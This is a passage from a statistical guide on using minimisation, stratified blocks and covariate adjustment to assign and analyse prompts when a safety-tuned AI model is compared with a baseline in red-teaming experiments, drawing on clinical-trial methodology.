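Balancing continuous factors directly can also make other factors less even than coin tosses would. Zhao and Hu show this by balancing a single factor with a bell-shaped distribution and constructing a second quantity that is uncorrelated with it but still depends on it. The variance of the imbalance in the second quantity is 57% higher than with coin tosses, which is the worst case when the balanced factor has this distribution. This happens because the assignment probability depends only on whether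 the result two paragraphs above is positive or negative, while the running total changes by the full size of the factor. The example contradicts an argument by Aickin, endorsed by Rosenberger and Sverdlov, that the part of an unrecorded factor that is uncorrelated with the balanced one should divide as evenly as under ordinary randomisation.

*Covariate-Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials without Inflated Variances* (Zhang, 2026) avoids this with a probability that changes gradually with the size of the imbalance. With one of Zhang's suggested settings, the 25th session would go to the baseline with probability 0.70. For the English fraud session, where the sums differ by only 1, the probability would be 0.54. This method balances the chosen factors less tightly, but in large samples the imbalance in any other factor varies no more than it would under simple randomisation.

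Zhao and Hu generally recommend bands, unless the researchers know how the factor affects the outcome. Methods that balance every stratum of the banded factors cannot cause the inflation. Marginal balancing of several factors may still cause it, and Zhang cites simulations that found inflation under Pocock and Simon's rule too. For a developer, one risk score in five bands is simple and avoids most of these difficulties.

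### Unequal ratios

A developer might want two sessions with the tuned model for every one with the baseline, perhaps because users will get the tuned model. Madurasinghe (2017), in *Sequence balance minimisation*, reports that measuring each arm's count against its target share while leaving *p* unchanged can miss the target ratio, especially when *p* is low. With *p* = 0.6, for example, the tuned model would get only 60% of sessions even if it were the preferred arm every time, short of the two-thirds the developer wanted.

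Using a different *p* for each arm brings the final ratio close to the target, but each unit's chance of getting the tuned model then rises and falls in a cycle. Madurasinghe describes an extreme case with one factor, a 2:1 ratio of tuned (T) to baseline (B), and *p* = 1. Each group of three units is allocated in the order TBT two-thirds of the time and BTT one-third of the time, so the third unit always goes to T. Blocked randomisation would also allow TTB and make all three orders equally likely.

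With continuous factors, an unequal ratio can also push factors that the rule ignores away from their target. Fang and Ma call this the *shift problem*. For instance, if the rule ignores prompt length, the tuned model might get 60% of the long prompts in the long run instead of the target 67%. Running more sessions would not correct the shift, and Zhang warns that the estimated effect may then settle on the wrong value. Equal targets prevent the shift because they make the arms symmetric. For unequal ratios, Fang and Ma, like Zhang, propose new rules that remove it.

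For ordinary categorical factors, the statisticians Kuznetsova and Tymofyeyev offer a simpler remedy. The developer runs minimisation on three fake arms with equal targets, sending sessions from two of them to the tuned model and sessions from the third to the baseline. If the preferred fake arm is chosen with probability *p* = 0.8, each of the other two is chosen with probability 0.1. The tuned model therefore gets the session with probability 0.9 if one of its fake arms is preferred and 0.2 if the baseline's is. Since the three fake arms are interchangeable, each is equally likely to be preferred, apart from ties, and the tuned model's overall chance is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2)/3 = 2/3 at every step. Coart and colleagues recommend this method, and Sealed Envelope, a company that runs randomisation for trials, describes using it in *Minimisation*.

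Madurasinghe proposed a different remedy, which balances within successive groups of three and allows all three orders. Ramsey and Brady, of Sealed Envelope, simulated both methods in *Comparison of minimisation methods for unbalanced allocation ratios* (2018) and found that fake arms kept closer to the target ratio. They could not fully reproduce Madurasinghe's results, but the published figures support the same conclusion. With one factor and the lowest *p*, Madurasinghe's method put an average of 10.7 of 30 units in an arm meant to have 10.

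Fake arms become awkward with some ratios. A 3:2 ratio needs five, and Kuznetsova and Tymofyeyev suggest other methods for small studies that would need many fake arms. A developer who mainly wants more experience with the tuned model can instead allocate equally between the arms, then test the tuned model in extra sessions that are left out of the comparison.

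## How much balance does it gain over stratified randomisation?

Minimisation balances the arms much better than stratified blocks do when there are many strata relative to the number of units, but only slightly better when there are few. The gain depends on how many blocks the experiment leaves unfinished. Aickin (2009) wrote in *A Simulation Study of the Validity and Efficiency of Design-Adaptive Allocation* that every investigation of methods like minimisation had found better balance on the factors.

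Unfinished blocks cause little imbalance when each stratum receives hundreds of units. But when many strata each receive only a few, unfinished blocks can add up to a sizeable imbalance across the whole trial, as *Selecting a randomization method for a multi-center clinical trial* points out.

Therneau, in *How many Stratification Factors is "Too Many" to Use*, gives a formula for the total. With blocks of two, a stratum that receives an even number of units splits evenly, and one that receives an odd number has one extra unit in one of the arms. Each extra unit is equally likely to be in either arm, so the expected square of the imbalance equals the expected number of odd strata. Suppose *n* units fall at random into *c* equally likely strata. The chance that a given stratum receives an odd number is ½[1 − (1 − 2/*c*)ⁿ]. Let *I* be the difference between the arms' counts at one level of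 one factor, and let *p*₁ be the share of all units at that level. The level contains *p*₁*c* strata, so

E(*I*²) = *p*₁(*c*/2)[1 − (1 − 2/*c*)ⁿ].

The square root of E(*I*²) is the root-mean-square imbalance, a measure of the imbalance's typical size. When every stratum has plenty of units, E(*I*²) is about *p*₁*c*/2, regardless of the experiment's size. When strata far outnumber units, E(*I*²) approaches *np*₁, the value for independent coin tosses, because almost every unit is alone in its stratum.

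Larger blocks leave more imbalance. *Improving the Balance of Unobserved Covariates From Information Theory in Multi-Arm Randomization* (Ma and Liu, 2023) uses an older result by Hallstrom and Davis that the expected squared imbalance, E(*I*²), is proportional to the block size plus one when strata are well filled. Blocks of four therefore give 5/3 the expected squared imbalance of blocks of two.

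### Therneau's simulations

Therneau worked on lung cancer trials that typically had 100 to 200 patients and several factors that influenced survival more than the treatment did. To see how much balance on one factor suffers as researchers add others, Therneau simulated trials of 100, 200 and 400 patients with up to 12 factors, each with two or three equally likely levels, and ran 500 simulations of each kind. The minimisation rule was essentially Taves's, with *p* = 1, except that ties went to the smaller arm. The stratified method used blocks of two so that uneven arm sizes would not unfairly disadvantage it.

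With 100 patients and two-level factors, the smallest possible root-mean-square imbalance is 0.7, because an odd number of patients cannot split evenly. A method that ignores the factor but keeps the arms equal in size gives 5, and coin tosses give 7.1. The results for one level of one factor were:

| Method and trial | 2 factors | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified, 100 patients | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
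| Minimisation, 100 patients | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Stratified, 400 patients | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.8 | 11.8 | 13.5 |
| Minimisation, 400 patients | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Stratified, 100 patients, three levels | 1.2 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Minimisation, 100 patients, three levels | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Minimisation, 100 patients, *p* = 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
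| Minimisation, 100 patients, *p* = 2/3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

With two factors, minimisation and stratified randomisation balance the groups almost equally well. With twelve two-level factors there are 4,096 strata, and stratifying 100 patients balances the groups no better than tossing a coin for each patient. Minimisation loses little of its benefit as factors are added, and Therneau estimated that it would take about 30 factors to halve it. Minimisation also performs the same with 100 patients as with 400, because the rule depends only on the differences between counts.

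Imbalance under stratified randomisation depends on the number of strata rather than the number of factors. Six two-level factors make 64 strata and leave an imbalance of 3.9, while six three-level factors make 729 and leave 5.4. The imbalance is smaller when factors are correlated, because some combinations become rare. When Therneau gave neighbouring two-level factors a correlation of 0.71, the stratified imbalance with eight factors fell from 5.9 to 3.6. Factors in red-teaming are often correlated too (new testers may mostly write in English, for instance), so a calculation that assumes equally likely strata tends to overstate the imbalance.

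Therneau's rule of thumb is that stratification has lost half its benefit once the number of strata reaches about *n*/2. E(*I*²) is then half of what it would be if the method ignored the factor and only kept the arms equal in size. With 100 patients in 50 strata, the typical imbalance is about 3.5, compared with 5 when the factor is ignored.

The last two rows of the table show how much a random element reduces balance. Therneau arrived at *p* = 0.9 by imagining a computer failure that forced staff to assign a fifth of patients by coin toss. Half of those tosses would agree with the computer anyway, so 90% of patients would still get the arm minimisation favours. This reduces balance only slightly. At *p* = 2/3 the loss is severe, and minimisation balances worse than blocks of two with two or four factors, and better only from about six. Blocks of two are very predictable, however, because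 the first assignment in each block determines the second. *How to Balance Prognostic Factors in Controlled Phase II Trials* (Martin, Le Malicot and colleagues, 2024) likewise cites a simulation study in which minimisation failed to control serious imbalances at 35% randomness, which corresponds to *p* = 0.65.

### The same calculation for prompts

Suppose an evaluator must assign 400 prompts, each to one of two models, and records ten harm categories, four languages, two levels of tester experience, five attack types and three planned conversation lengths. That makes 10 × 4 × 2 × 5 × 3 = 1,200 strata, or three for every prompt. If all are equally likely, the formula gives, for prompts from new testers,

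E(*I*²) = ½ × 600 × [1 − (1 − 1/600)⁴⁰⁰] ≈ 146,

so the typical imbalance is about 12. Ignoring tester experience but keeping the arms equal in size would give √(400 × ½ × ½) = 10. Minimisation would give about 1, judging by Therneau's results for four and six factors.

Stratifying with 1,200 lists balances tester experience only slightly better than ignoring it, although the 12 makes it look worse. Part of the 12 arises because the arms differ in size, typically by about 17 prompts, when each stratum has its own list and nothing restricts the total. A developer compares rates of harmful responses, so the share of each arm's prompts that come from new testers matters more than the number. That share typically differs between the arms by 5 percentage points if the evaluator ignores experience, 4.3 points with stratified blocks of two and 0.5 points with minimisation.

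Therneau's rule of thumb understates the benefit of stratification when balance is measured by the difference between the arms' shares. With *n*/2 strata, stratification still removes about three-quarters of the expected squared difference, rather than half. The developer's 120 conversations in 48 strata are close to this point. Ignoring tester experience would leave a typical difference of 9.1 percentage points between the arms in the share of conversations with new testers. Minimisation would reduce this to less than 2 points, but stratified blocks would also help, reducing it to 4.1 points with blocks of two and 5.4 with blocks of four.

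If tester identity is added as a factor and each of the 12 testers has a fixed level of experience, identity replaces experience in the strata, giving 6 × 4 × 12 = 288 strata for 120 conversations. Medical trials can also have more strata than patients when hospital is a factor. Martin and colleagues took the patients of six digestive cancer trials, shuffled their order of arrival and reassigned them 1,000 times with each method, using *p* = 0.8 for minimisation. One trial had 276 patients and 624 strata, because it had 52 hospitals. Minimisation left smaller imbalances in total numbers and on single factors, and its advantage grew with the number of hospitals. When the researchers dropped hospital from the factors, the two methods differed much less. They also simulated the outcomes of two of the trials, and neither method's estimates were consistently closer to the published results.

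Minimisation can perform about as well in designs more complicated than Therneau's. *Statistical Design and Rationale of the Biomarkers for Evaluating Spine Treatments (BEST)* (2025) reports simulations of a version that allows for patients who cannot have some of the treatments. With 600 participants and four factors, the largest imbalance on any factor had a median of three people. This figure is for the worst-balanced factor in each simulated trial, so it is compatible with Therneau's typical value of about 1 for a single factor.

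### When stratified blocks are enough

A developer with few strata and many units gains almost nothing from minimisation. If an automated tester runs 10,000 separate conversations in the same 48 strata, stratified randomisation with blocks of four typically leaves the arms about 0.06 percentage points apart in the share of conversations at either level of a two-level factor. Even coin tosses would typically leave them only about 1 point apart.

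*Choosing and evaluating randomisation methods in clinical trials* reports interviews with statisticians about their practice. One said they might consider minimisation for a small trial but would generally use stratified blocks for one of reasonable size. Some had reservations about stratified blocks when there are many strata, for instance because the hospital is a factor. According to the review *Allocation techniques for balance at baseline in cluster randomized trials*, minimisation's advantage is greatest in small trials and persists until the sample exceeds 1,000. But the advantage also depends on the number of strata. Minimisation is unnecessary for 200 conversations in four strata but could still help with 2,000 conversations in 1,500 strata. Automated prompts will usually be numerous enough for stratified blocks, but sessions with paid human testers often will not.

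### Balance within combinations of factors

Stratified blocks balance each combination of factors directly, an advantage that results for single factors do not show. In the trials that Martin and colleagues reassigned, stratified blocks left smaller imbalances within strata than minimisation did.

Hu and Zhang (2020), in *On the Theory of Covariate-Adaptive Designs*, proved that this difference is built into the method. Under Pocock and Simon's rule with a random element, the typical imbalance in total numbers and at each level of each factor stays bounded, however many units enter. The imbalance within every stratum, and on any factor that the developer leaves out of the rule, grows in proportion to √*n*. Zhang (2023), in *Asymptotic Properties of Multi-Treatment Covariate Adaptive Randomization Procedures*, extended the bound on single factors to deterministic minimisation. Both proofs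 assume that units arrive independently from an unchanging mix. Testers who finish all the cyber requests before starting on fraud would violate this assumption, although the rule would still push the counts at each level back towards equality.

A case with two factors shows where the growth comes from. Suppose conversations concern either cyberattacks or fraud and are either in English or in another language, and both factors are perfectly balanced between the models. If the tuned model has *d* more English cyberattack conversations than the baseline, it must have *d* fewer cyberattack conversations in other languages, *d* fewer English fraud conversations and *d* more fraud conversations in other languages. These differences cancel on both factors, so the rule does not limit *d*. If the four combinations are equally common, the typical size of *d* is about √*n*/4, which is 2.5 for 100 conversations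 and 5 for 400, but it falls from 10% to 5% of the conversations in each combination.

Therneau's simulations gave similar results. With 100 patients, minimisation left an imbalance of 2.4 to 2.7 in such a combination, however many other factors it balanced. Stratified blocks left an imbalance of 0.7 with two factors, 2.8 with six and 4.9 with twelve. Stratified blocks therefore balanced combinations better only when there were few strata.

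Whether this matters depends on how the factors affect the outcome. Zhang proves that minimisation keeps the difference in total risk between the arms bounded only if each unit's risk is a sum of separate contributions from the factors. Balancing each factor is enough if, for example, the baseline is weak on cyber requests and in Portuguese and the two weaknesses simply add up, but not if the failures are concentrated in one combination, as in the earlier example of cyber requests in other languages. Rosenberger and Sverdlov describe simulations by Tu and colleagues, who found minimisation worse than stratification at reducing error rates and argued that balancing single factors is not enough when factors interact. Rosenberger and Sverdlov also cite a later paper that found little difference in statistical power between the methods.

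The safety tuning may also work for only one combination of category and language. Suppose it stops harmful answers about self-harm in Portuguese and changes nothing else. The evaluation with 400 prompts has ten categories and four languages, so each of the 40 combinations has ten prompts on average. Balancing category and language separately removes only about a third of the variance that coin tosses would leave within a combination, so 6–4 and 7–3 splits between the models will be common. The tuned model might answer only three of the Portuguese self-harm prompts, the only kind on which it differs from the baseline. The improvement would barely change an average over all 400 prompts, because this combination is a fortieth of the total.

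The remedy is again to enter the pair as a single factor, here with 40 levels. Therneau tested an extreme version, balancing every pair of factors (15 pairs when there were six factors). The imbalance within each combination of two factors' levels fell to between 0.7 and 2.1, depending on the number of factors, and single factors remained well balanced, with imbalances of 0.9 to 1.4. A developer would need to do this only for the few pairs that matter. Even a perfect split would give each model just five self-harm prompts in Portuguese, though, so a developer who suspects an effect on those prompts should also collect more of them.

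Hu and Zhang recommend always using the extension that includes a term for imbalance within the new unit's stratum. They prove that any positive weight on this term keeps the imbalance within every stratum bounded. They suggest a weight of about one half when strata are few and well filled, and smaller weights when strata are numerous. But this bound is a large-sample result, so it means little with 1,200 strata and 400 prompts. Only about 60 of the prompts would fall in a stratum that already contained one, and the extra term would be zero for the rest. Combining the one or two pairs of factors that matter is more useful in an experiment of that size.

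### Factors that nobody recorded

Aickin argued in 2001 that balancing recorded factors could never make unrecorded ones less even, though some critics argue that it could. The argument splits an unrecorded factor into two parts. If that factor is how cunning a prompt is, the first part is the cunning that a linear regression on tester experience predicts, and balancing experience balances this part too. The rest should divide as it would under ordinary randomisation.

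Zhao and Hu's counterexample shows that the step about the remainder can fail for a continuous factor, but it holds for a single categorical one. The regression can then fit a separate average for each level, so the remainder averages zero at every level and the balancing cannot affect it. With several factors balanced separately, the remainder may still depend on their combinations, so the inflation that Zhang describes is still possible. However, Zhang's earlier paper shows that for categorical factors the imbalance in anything unrecorded grows no faster than √*n*, the rate for coin tosses.

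Simulations by Ma and Liu suggest that there is little danger of minimisation making unrecorded factors less balanced in ordinary cases. They simulated 10,000 trials of 500 units, with three arms, two recorded factors and two unrecorded ones. When an unrecorded factor was unrelated to the recorded ones, the number of units at one of its levels in the smallest arm typically missed its target by 6.3 with simple randomisation and by 4.4 with minimisation. Minimisation did better only because it kept the arms' sizes close to their targets, which ordinary blocks would also do. When the unrecorded factor matched a recorded one in five units out of six, the typical miss with minimisation fell to 3.4.

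Ma and Liu then increased the recorded factors to ten, which made 1,024 strata. Stratified blocks balanced the unrecorded factors hardly better than simple randomisation, while minimisation kept its advantage as long as the recorded factors predicted the unrecorded ones. These simulations cover only a few arrangements of factors, so they do not rule out the inflation that Zhang describes. But they suggest that a developer worried about uneven cunning should look for a recorded factor that predicts it, such as each tester's past success rate, to include in the minimisation.

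## Does better balance make the comparison more precise, and how should it be analysed?

Better balance makes a comparison somewhat more precise, but adjusting for the same factors in the analysis achieves nearly as much. Suppose a developer runs 400 prompts, 200 on each model. Half the prompts are hard and half easy, and both models give harmful responses to 35% of the hard prompts and 5% of the easy ones. So the tuning has no effect, and each model's true harmful-response rate is 20%.

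If the assignment ignores difficulty and only keeps the arms equal in size, one arm typically gets 10 more hard prompts than the other. The tuned model might get 105 and the baseline 95, a difference of 5 percentage points in the share of hard prompts. Since hard prompts are 30 points more likely to draw a harmful response, the tuned model looks 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5 points worse than the baseline.

Removing this imbalance lowers the standard error. Across all prompts, the variance of the score (1 for a harmful response, 0 otherwise) is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, so the standard error of the difference between the models is √(2 × 0.16/200), or 4.0 points. Among hard prompts the variance is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, and among easy ones it is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, for an average of 0.1375. If each model gets exactly 100 hard prompts, only this variation within each kind of prompt affects the comparison, and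 the standard error falls to √(2 × 0.1375/200), or 3.7 points. The variance of the difference is 14% lower, so 172 balanced prompts per arm would be as precise as 200 assigned without regard to difficulty.

Few factors would lower the variance much more than this. Even if the hard prompts drew a harmful response 40% of the time and the easy ones never did, balancing would lower it by only 25%. The gain almost disappears when failures are rare, as they are for many safety-tuned models. With rates of 3.5% and 0.5%, a tenth of those in the example, balancing lowers the variance by about 1%, because difficulty then does little to predict which prompts will succeed.

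### Correcting for the factor afterwards

*Covariate adjustment* means correcting for the factors during the analysis. With one factor, the developer can compare the models separately on hard prompts and on easy ones, then average the two differences. In the example, both differences are zero apart from chance, so the spurious 1.5-point difference disappears even though the split was 105 to 95.

The uneven split reduces precision very little. The variance of the comparison on hard prompts is proportional to 1/105 + 1/95 = 0.02005, which is 0.25% higher than the 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02 for an even split. The increase is the same for easy prompts. The standard error is 3.7 points with either split.

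Atkinson (2014), in *Selecting a Biased-Coin Design*, expresses this cost as a *loss*, the number of units' worth of information that imbalance wastes. If *n* is the total number of units and σ² is the variance that remains after adjustment, the estimated difference has variance

4σ²/(*n* − *L*),

where *L* is the loss. In the example *L* is 1, so the imbalance wastes the information from one prompt in 400.

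If a coin toss allocates each unit, the loss averages *q*, the number of terms in the analysis apart from the difference between the models. These are one term for the overall level and one for each level of a factor after its first. The developer's 120 conversations, with six harm categories, four languages and two grades of experience, need 1 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 10 terms. Coin tosses would lose 10 conversations' worth of information on average, or 8%. The larger evaluation of 400 prompts with five factors needs 20 terms, so the average loss would be 5%. A developer who adjusts for the factors cannot gain more than these amounts from any method of balancing.

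Minimisation recovers most of this loss. Atkinson simulated trials with four covariates, so *q* was 5. With 200 patients, the average loss was 1.5 patients under deterministic minimisation and 2.0 at *p* = 2/3, saving three patients or slightly more compared with coin tosses. With 50 patients, the losses were 1.8 and 2.9, saving between 4% and 6% of the sample. Some loss remained because the covariates were continuous and minimisation balanced only whether each was above or below its mean. Atkinson's own randomised design, which uses the actual values, lost 1.0 with 200 patients. Atkinson considers the average effect of imbalance on precision negligible except in very small trials.

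### The dispute over balancing

Richard Peto and colleagues argued in the 1970s that cancer trialists could use simple randomisation and account for important factors in the analysis. Senn agrees in *Why I hate Minimisation*, writing that "fitting is more important than balancing", and wants trialists to abandon minimisation. Senn accepts that balance improves efficiency but thinks minimisation adds very little.

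Senn illustrates the point with two imaginary trials. In the first, 34 men and 15 women get the treatment, while 26 men and 25 women get a placebo. In the second, each arm has 26 men and 15 women. The first trial is more informative, although the second looks more trustworthy. The first contains the same patients plus 18 more, and an analysis that compares men with men and women with women can use the extra patients.

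The case for balancing is strongest in small experiments. *Handling misclassified stratification variables in the analysis of randomised trials* lists better precision and greater credibility as advantages of stratified randomisation, particularly in small trials. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, suggests that restricted methods may be useful below about 200 participants, and that larger trials may also benefit if they stop early or need more power at interim analyses. By Atkinson's measure, the average loss from coin tosses is the same number of units at every stage, so a developer who looks at the results after 40 of the 120 conversations loses on average a quarter of the information, compared with 8% at the end.

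Small experiments can also have too few harmful responses to adjust for every factor. If 10% of the 120 conversations produce a harmful response, the developer has only 12 harmful responses from which to estimate ten terms and the difference between the models. Minimisation can balance all the factors, and the analysis can then adjust for only the one or two that matter most. Coart and colleagues note that balancing and adjustment may need different numbers of factors.

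Balance adds less credibility than it appears to, because a developer can specify the adjustments before seeing any results. But outsiders may distrust a company's test of its own model if the baseline faced visibly harder prompts, and balance avoids that objection with little effort.

### Evidence from cancer and eye-disease trials

Coart and colleagues tested both sides' claims on data from real patients. Most of them work at IDDI, which runs clinical trials and uses minimisation, so they have a stake in the method. Even so, their results give Senn considerable support.

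Coart and colleagues first used the ovarian cancer data that their five risk groups came from. These data covered 1,198 patients in four chemotherapy trials, and every recorded factor strongly predicted survival. They drew 500 simulated trials, each with 500 patients in 20 hospitals, and assigned the patients by simple randomisation, stratified blocks of four or minimisation with *p* = 0.9. Then they either left survival unchanged or gave the treated patients a 30% lower risk of death.

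With hospital and five other factors in the scheme, the number of patients in the worst-balanced factor level differed between the arms by an average of 20.0 under stratified blocks and 4.1 under minimisation. Under simple randomisation, the difference was 23.1. The total number of patients in each arm differed by 13.6 with stratified blocks and 1.3 with minimisation. Stratified blocks gave better balance only within strata, where the difference was 2.0 patients, compared with 3.8 for minimisation.

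This large improvement in balance hardly changed the test's power, the chance of detecting a real effect:

| Assignment | Analysis | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple randomisation | Unadjusted | 5.2% | 72% |
| Stratified blocks, five factors | Unadjusted | 4.1% | 76% |
| Minimisation, five factors | Unadjusted | 3.5% | 75% |
| Simple randomisation | Stratified by one factor | 4.3% | 79% |
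| Stratified blocks, five factors | Stratified by one factor | 3.4% | 81% |
| Minimisation, five factors | Stratified by one factor | 3.5% | 81% |

Adjusting for a single factor after simple randomisation raised power more than balancing five factors and then ignoring them in the analysis. An analysis stratified by all five factors had 86% power after simple randomisation, 85% after stratified blocks and 89% after minimisation. With 500 simulations, the standard error is about 1 percentage point for the false-positive rates and 2 for power, so the smaller differences may be noise. Buyse (2006), in *Minimization, permuted blocks and simple randomization*, had already concluded from an earlier version of these simulations that balancing increased power negligibly and stratified analysis increased it more.

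Stratifying the analysis too finely reduces its power. When Coart and colleagues compared patients only within combinations of hospital, a risk score and all five factors, power fell to between 41% and 46% whatever the assignment method, because many combinations held too few patients to compare. A developer with 120 conversations in 48 strata would have the same problem, since a stratum contributes nothing if all its conversations went to one model. Fitting a separate term for each factor avoids this, and Senn, Anisimov and Fedorov argue in *Comparisons of minimization and Atkinson's algorithm* that fitting many covariates may be less of a problem than people suppose.

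Coart and colleagues examined 50 real trials that used minimisation, with 28 to 3,509 patients each and a median of 155. Arm sizes missed the planned ratio by an average of 1.8 patients. The worst-balanced factor level was off by 3.1 patients on average and never by more than seven. Age was not a minimisation factor in 42 of the trials, and in those the numbers of older or younger patients differed between arms by 5.7 on average and by up to 21.

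The trials with more than 500 patients give little sign that minimisation balanced age. Their average difference for age was 10.8, while keeping two arms of 250 equal in size would by itself leave an average difference of about 9 in each half of the age range, and more in larger trials. The 10.8 is well below the 23.1 from simple randomisation in the ovarian simulations, and Coart and colleagues suggest that balancing related factors may have helped. But the comparison is unfair because the 23.1 is the worst result among many factor levels.

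The second dataset came from a trial of three doses of pegaptanib, a drug for age-related loss of vision, against a sham injection. It is closer to a red-teaming study because the outcome was yes or no (whether a patient lost a given amount of vision within a year). The trial had 586 patients at 58 sites and used minimisation with *p* = 0.8. The standard test, stratified by two disease factors, gave *p*-values of 0.016, 0.032 and 0.129 for the low, medium and high doses. Stratifying by site as well raised the value for the medium dose to 0.081, which was no longer significant. The unadjusted test did as well as the one stratified by disease factors, because neither factor noticeably predicted loss of vision.

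### Why an unadjusted test is too cautious

The standard variance formula for an unadjusted comparison assumes that the two arms vary independently, but Kahan and Morris (2011), in *Stratified randomisation*, show that balancing makes their results correlated. If unusually many hard prompts enter the experiment, both models get their share and both rates rise. The formula leaves out this covariance and so overstates the variance, which makes false positives too rare and lowers power. The same thing would happen if a developer analysed paired answers as though they came from different prompts.

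In the example with 400 prompts, balancing brings the true standard error down to 3.7 points, but the unadjusted formula still gives 4.0. The following figures assume a true difference of 10 points for power, and the same standard errors as before:

| Assignment | Analysis | True standard error | Standard error in the test | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty ignored | Unadjusted | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5% | 71% |
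| Difficulty balanced | Unadjusted | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.4% | 72% |
| Difficulty ignored | Adjusted | 3.7 | 3.7 | 5% | 77% |
| Difficulty balanced | Adjusted | 3.7 | 3.7 | 5% | 77% |

If a developer balances the groups but does not adjust for the balanced factors in the analysis, the estimate is more precise but the significance test loses nearly all the benefit. The ovarian simulations show much the same pattern.

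Some trialists defend the unadjusted test because it is conservative. Senn replies that anyone who wants conservative inference could simply double every standard error. When someone pools several studies, the overstated variance also gives a balanced study less weight than an unbalanced one, although it deserves more. Caution can also make a safety evaluation less safe, because a conservative test is more likely to miss a deterioration when the developer is checking whether the tuning has made the model worse at something.

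The usual advice is therefore to adjust the analysis for the balancing factors, and trialists have moved towards doing so. According to *Use of randomisation in clinical trials*, a survey of British practice, almost a quarter of those using minimisation in 2003 said they never adjusted for prognostic factors. By 2011 none said this, and 40% said they always adjusted for the minimisation factors.

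Recent theory supports the advice. *Shape-Preserving Covariate Adjustment via Empirical Likelihood in Randomized Experiment* (2026) proves that, for its estimators, the same variance formula holds under simple randomisation and minimisation, provided the adjustment includes every level of the balancing factors. If the adjustment omits some levels, the correct formula depends on the assignment method, and nobody has derived the formula for minimisation in that case.

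An ordinary test can also err in the other direction. In the earlier examples, minimisation spread an unrecorded factor less evenly than coin tosses do, which would imply more error than the standard formula allows for. In *An Improved Minimization Method*, Tao and Zhang (2026) propose a version that removes this extra error while keeping the usual fixed allocation probability and the balance on single factors.

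### Yes-or-no outcomes, counts and waiting times

*Adjusting for multiple prognostic factors in the analysis of randomised trials* gives two common methods for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a response is harmful. The Mantel–Haenszel method compares the models within each stratum and combines the results. Logistic regression models the odds of a harmful response, with a term for each prognostic factor.

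Adjusting a logistic regression changes what its odds ratio means. Suppose the tuning halves the odds of a harmful response on both hard and easy prompts. The rate falls from 35% to 21.2% on hard prompts and from 5% to 2.6% on easy ones, so the overall rate falls from 20% to 11.9%. The overall odds ratio is 0.54 rather than 0.50, even with perfect balance. A developer who wants the difference in rates can use the fitted model to predict each prompt's chance of a harmful response from each AI model, average the predictions for each AI model, and subtract one average from the other.

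The unadjusted test can be far too conservative when the factors strongly affect the outcome. Zhai and Hu (2026), in *Valid test for multi-arm trials with generalized linear models under covariate-adaptive randomization*, simulated yes-or-no outcomes with two factors that multiplied the odds by about 2.7 and 7.4. With three arms and 300 units, the unadjusted test after minimisation gave false positives in 1.4% of experiments instead of the intended 5%. With stratified blocks, the rate was 1.9%.

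Zhai and Hu correct the test by changing its variance, without putting the factors in the model. For two arms, the variance of the usual test statistic, which should be 1, is really

(*V* + *H*) / [*r*(1 − *r*)].

Here *r* is the overall harmful-response rate, *V* is the average variance within strata, and *H* is the variance due to imbalances that the method leaves within strata. In the example with one balanced factor, *H* is zero and the result is 0.1375/0.16 = 0.86. The corrected test replaces the denominator with estimates of *V* and *H*. The developer estimates *H* by running the minimisation program many times on the same units. In the simulation, this correction raised the false-positive rate to 4.3%.

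Zhai and Hu show that the size of *H* determines how conservative the unadjusted test is. *H* is negligible if the factors' contributions are additive, and larger if harmful responses are concentrated in one combination of factors. *Strong Simultaneous Inference for Restricted Mean Survival Time Processes in Multi-Arm Trials* (2026) likewise concludes that the simpler formula, which omits *H*, is adequate after minimisation when the contributions are roughly additive. Its theory requires every arm to have some chance of receiving each unit, which excludes *p* = 1.

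With other outcomes, an unadjusted test can produce too many false positives. If the developer counts harmful replies per session and analyses them with a Poisson model, Zhai and Hu's results suggest a false positive rate close to 5% (5.7% in their simulation with 300 units). With an exponential model, which a developer might use for the time until the first harmful reply, the rate was 17%. *Testing for treatment effect in covariate-adaptive randomized trials with generalized linear models* (2020) had already described such inflated error rates. The exponential model causes the inflation because it ties the variance to the mean and so underestimates the variation when sessions differ in kind. Balancing is not the cause, and allocating by coin toss instead would raise the false positive rate further.

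Standard survival tests, which do not assume an exponential distribution, perform better. *Validity of tests for time-to-event endpoints* (Johnson, Gekhtman and Kuznetsova, 2022) shows, partly by proof and partly by simulation, that these tests are conservative after minimisation with *p* of at least 0.8 when the model omits relevant factors.

Unequal arms can also be more precise for yes-or-no outcomes, because a rate near zero varies less than one near 50%. If the baseline fails on 20% of prompts and the tuned model on 10%, the best split gives the baseline 57% of prompts and lowers the variance by only 2% compared with an equal split. If the tuned model fails on 1%, the best split gives the baseline 80% of prompts and lowers the variance by 27%. But the developer seldom knows the rates in advance, and a difference as large as the second would be easy to detect with equal arms.

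### Replaying the assignments

A *re-randomisation test* avoids the variance formula by using the assignment program itself:

1. Keep the units' order, factors and outcomes exactly as they were.
2. Run the same minimisation program again with new random numbers to get a new sequence of assignments.
3. Calculate the difference in harmful-response rates as if the units had gone to those arms.
4. Repeat this many times, for instance 10,000.
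5. Count the replays whose difference, in either direction, is at least as large as the real one. With *B* replays and a count of *k*, the *p*-value is (*k* + 1)/(*B* + 1).

If the tuning has no effect on any unit, the outcomes would have been the same under any assignment, so the replays show how large a difference chance alone produces. Shuffling the labels instead would not work, because it creates sequences that minimisation would rarely or never produce. In the example with 400 prompts, the replayed differences would vary by 3.7 points rather than 4.0, so the test would have the right false-positive rate even without adjustment. Coart and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration generally prefers this kind of test after minimisation. The test also remains valid if conditions drift, for example because testers improve over the weeks.

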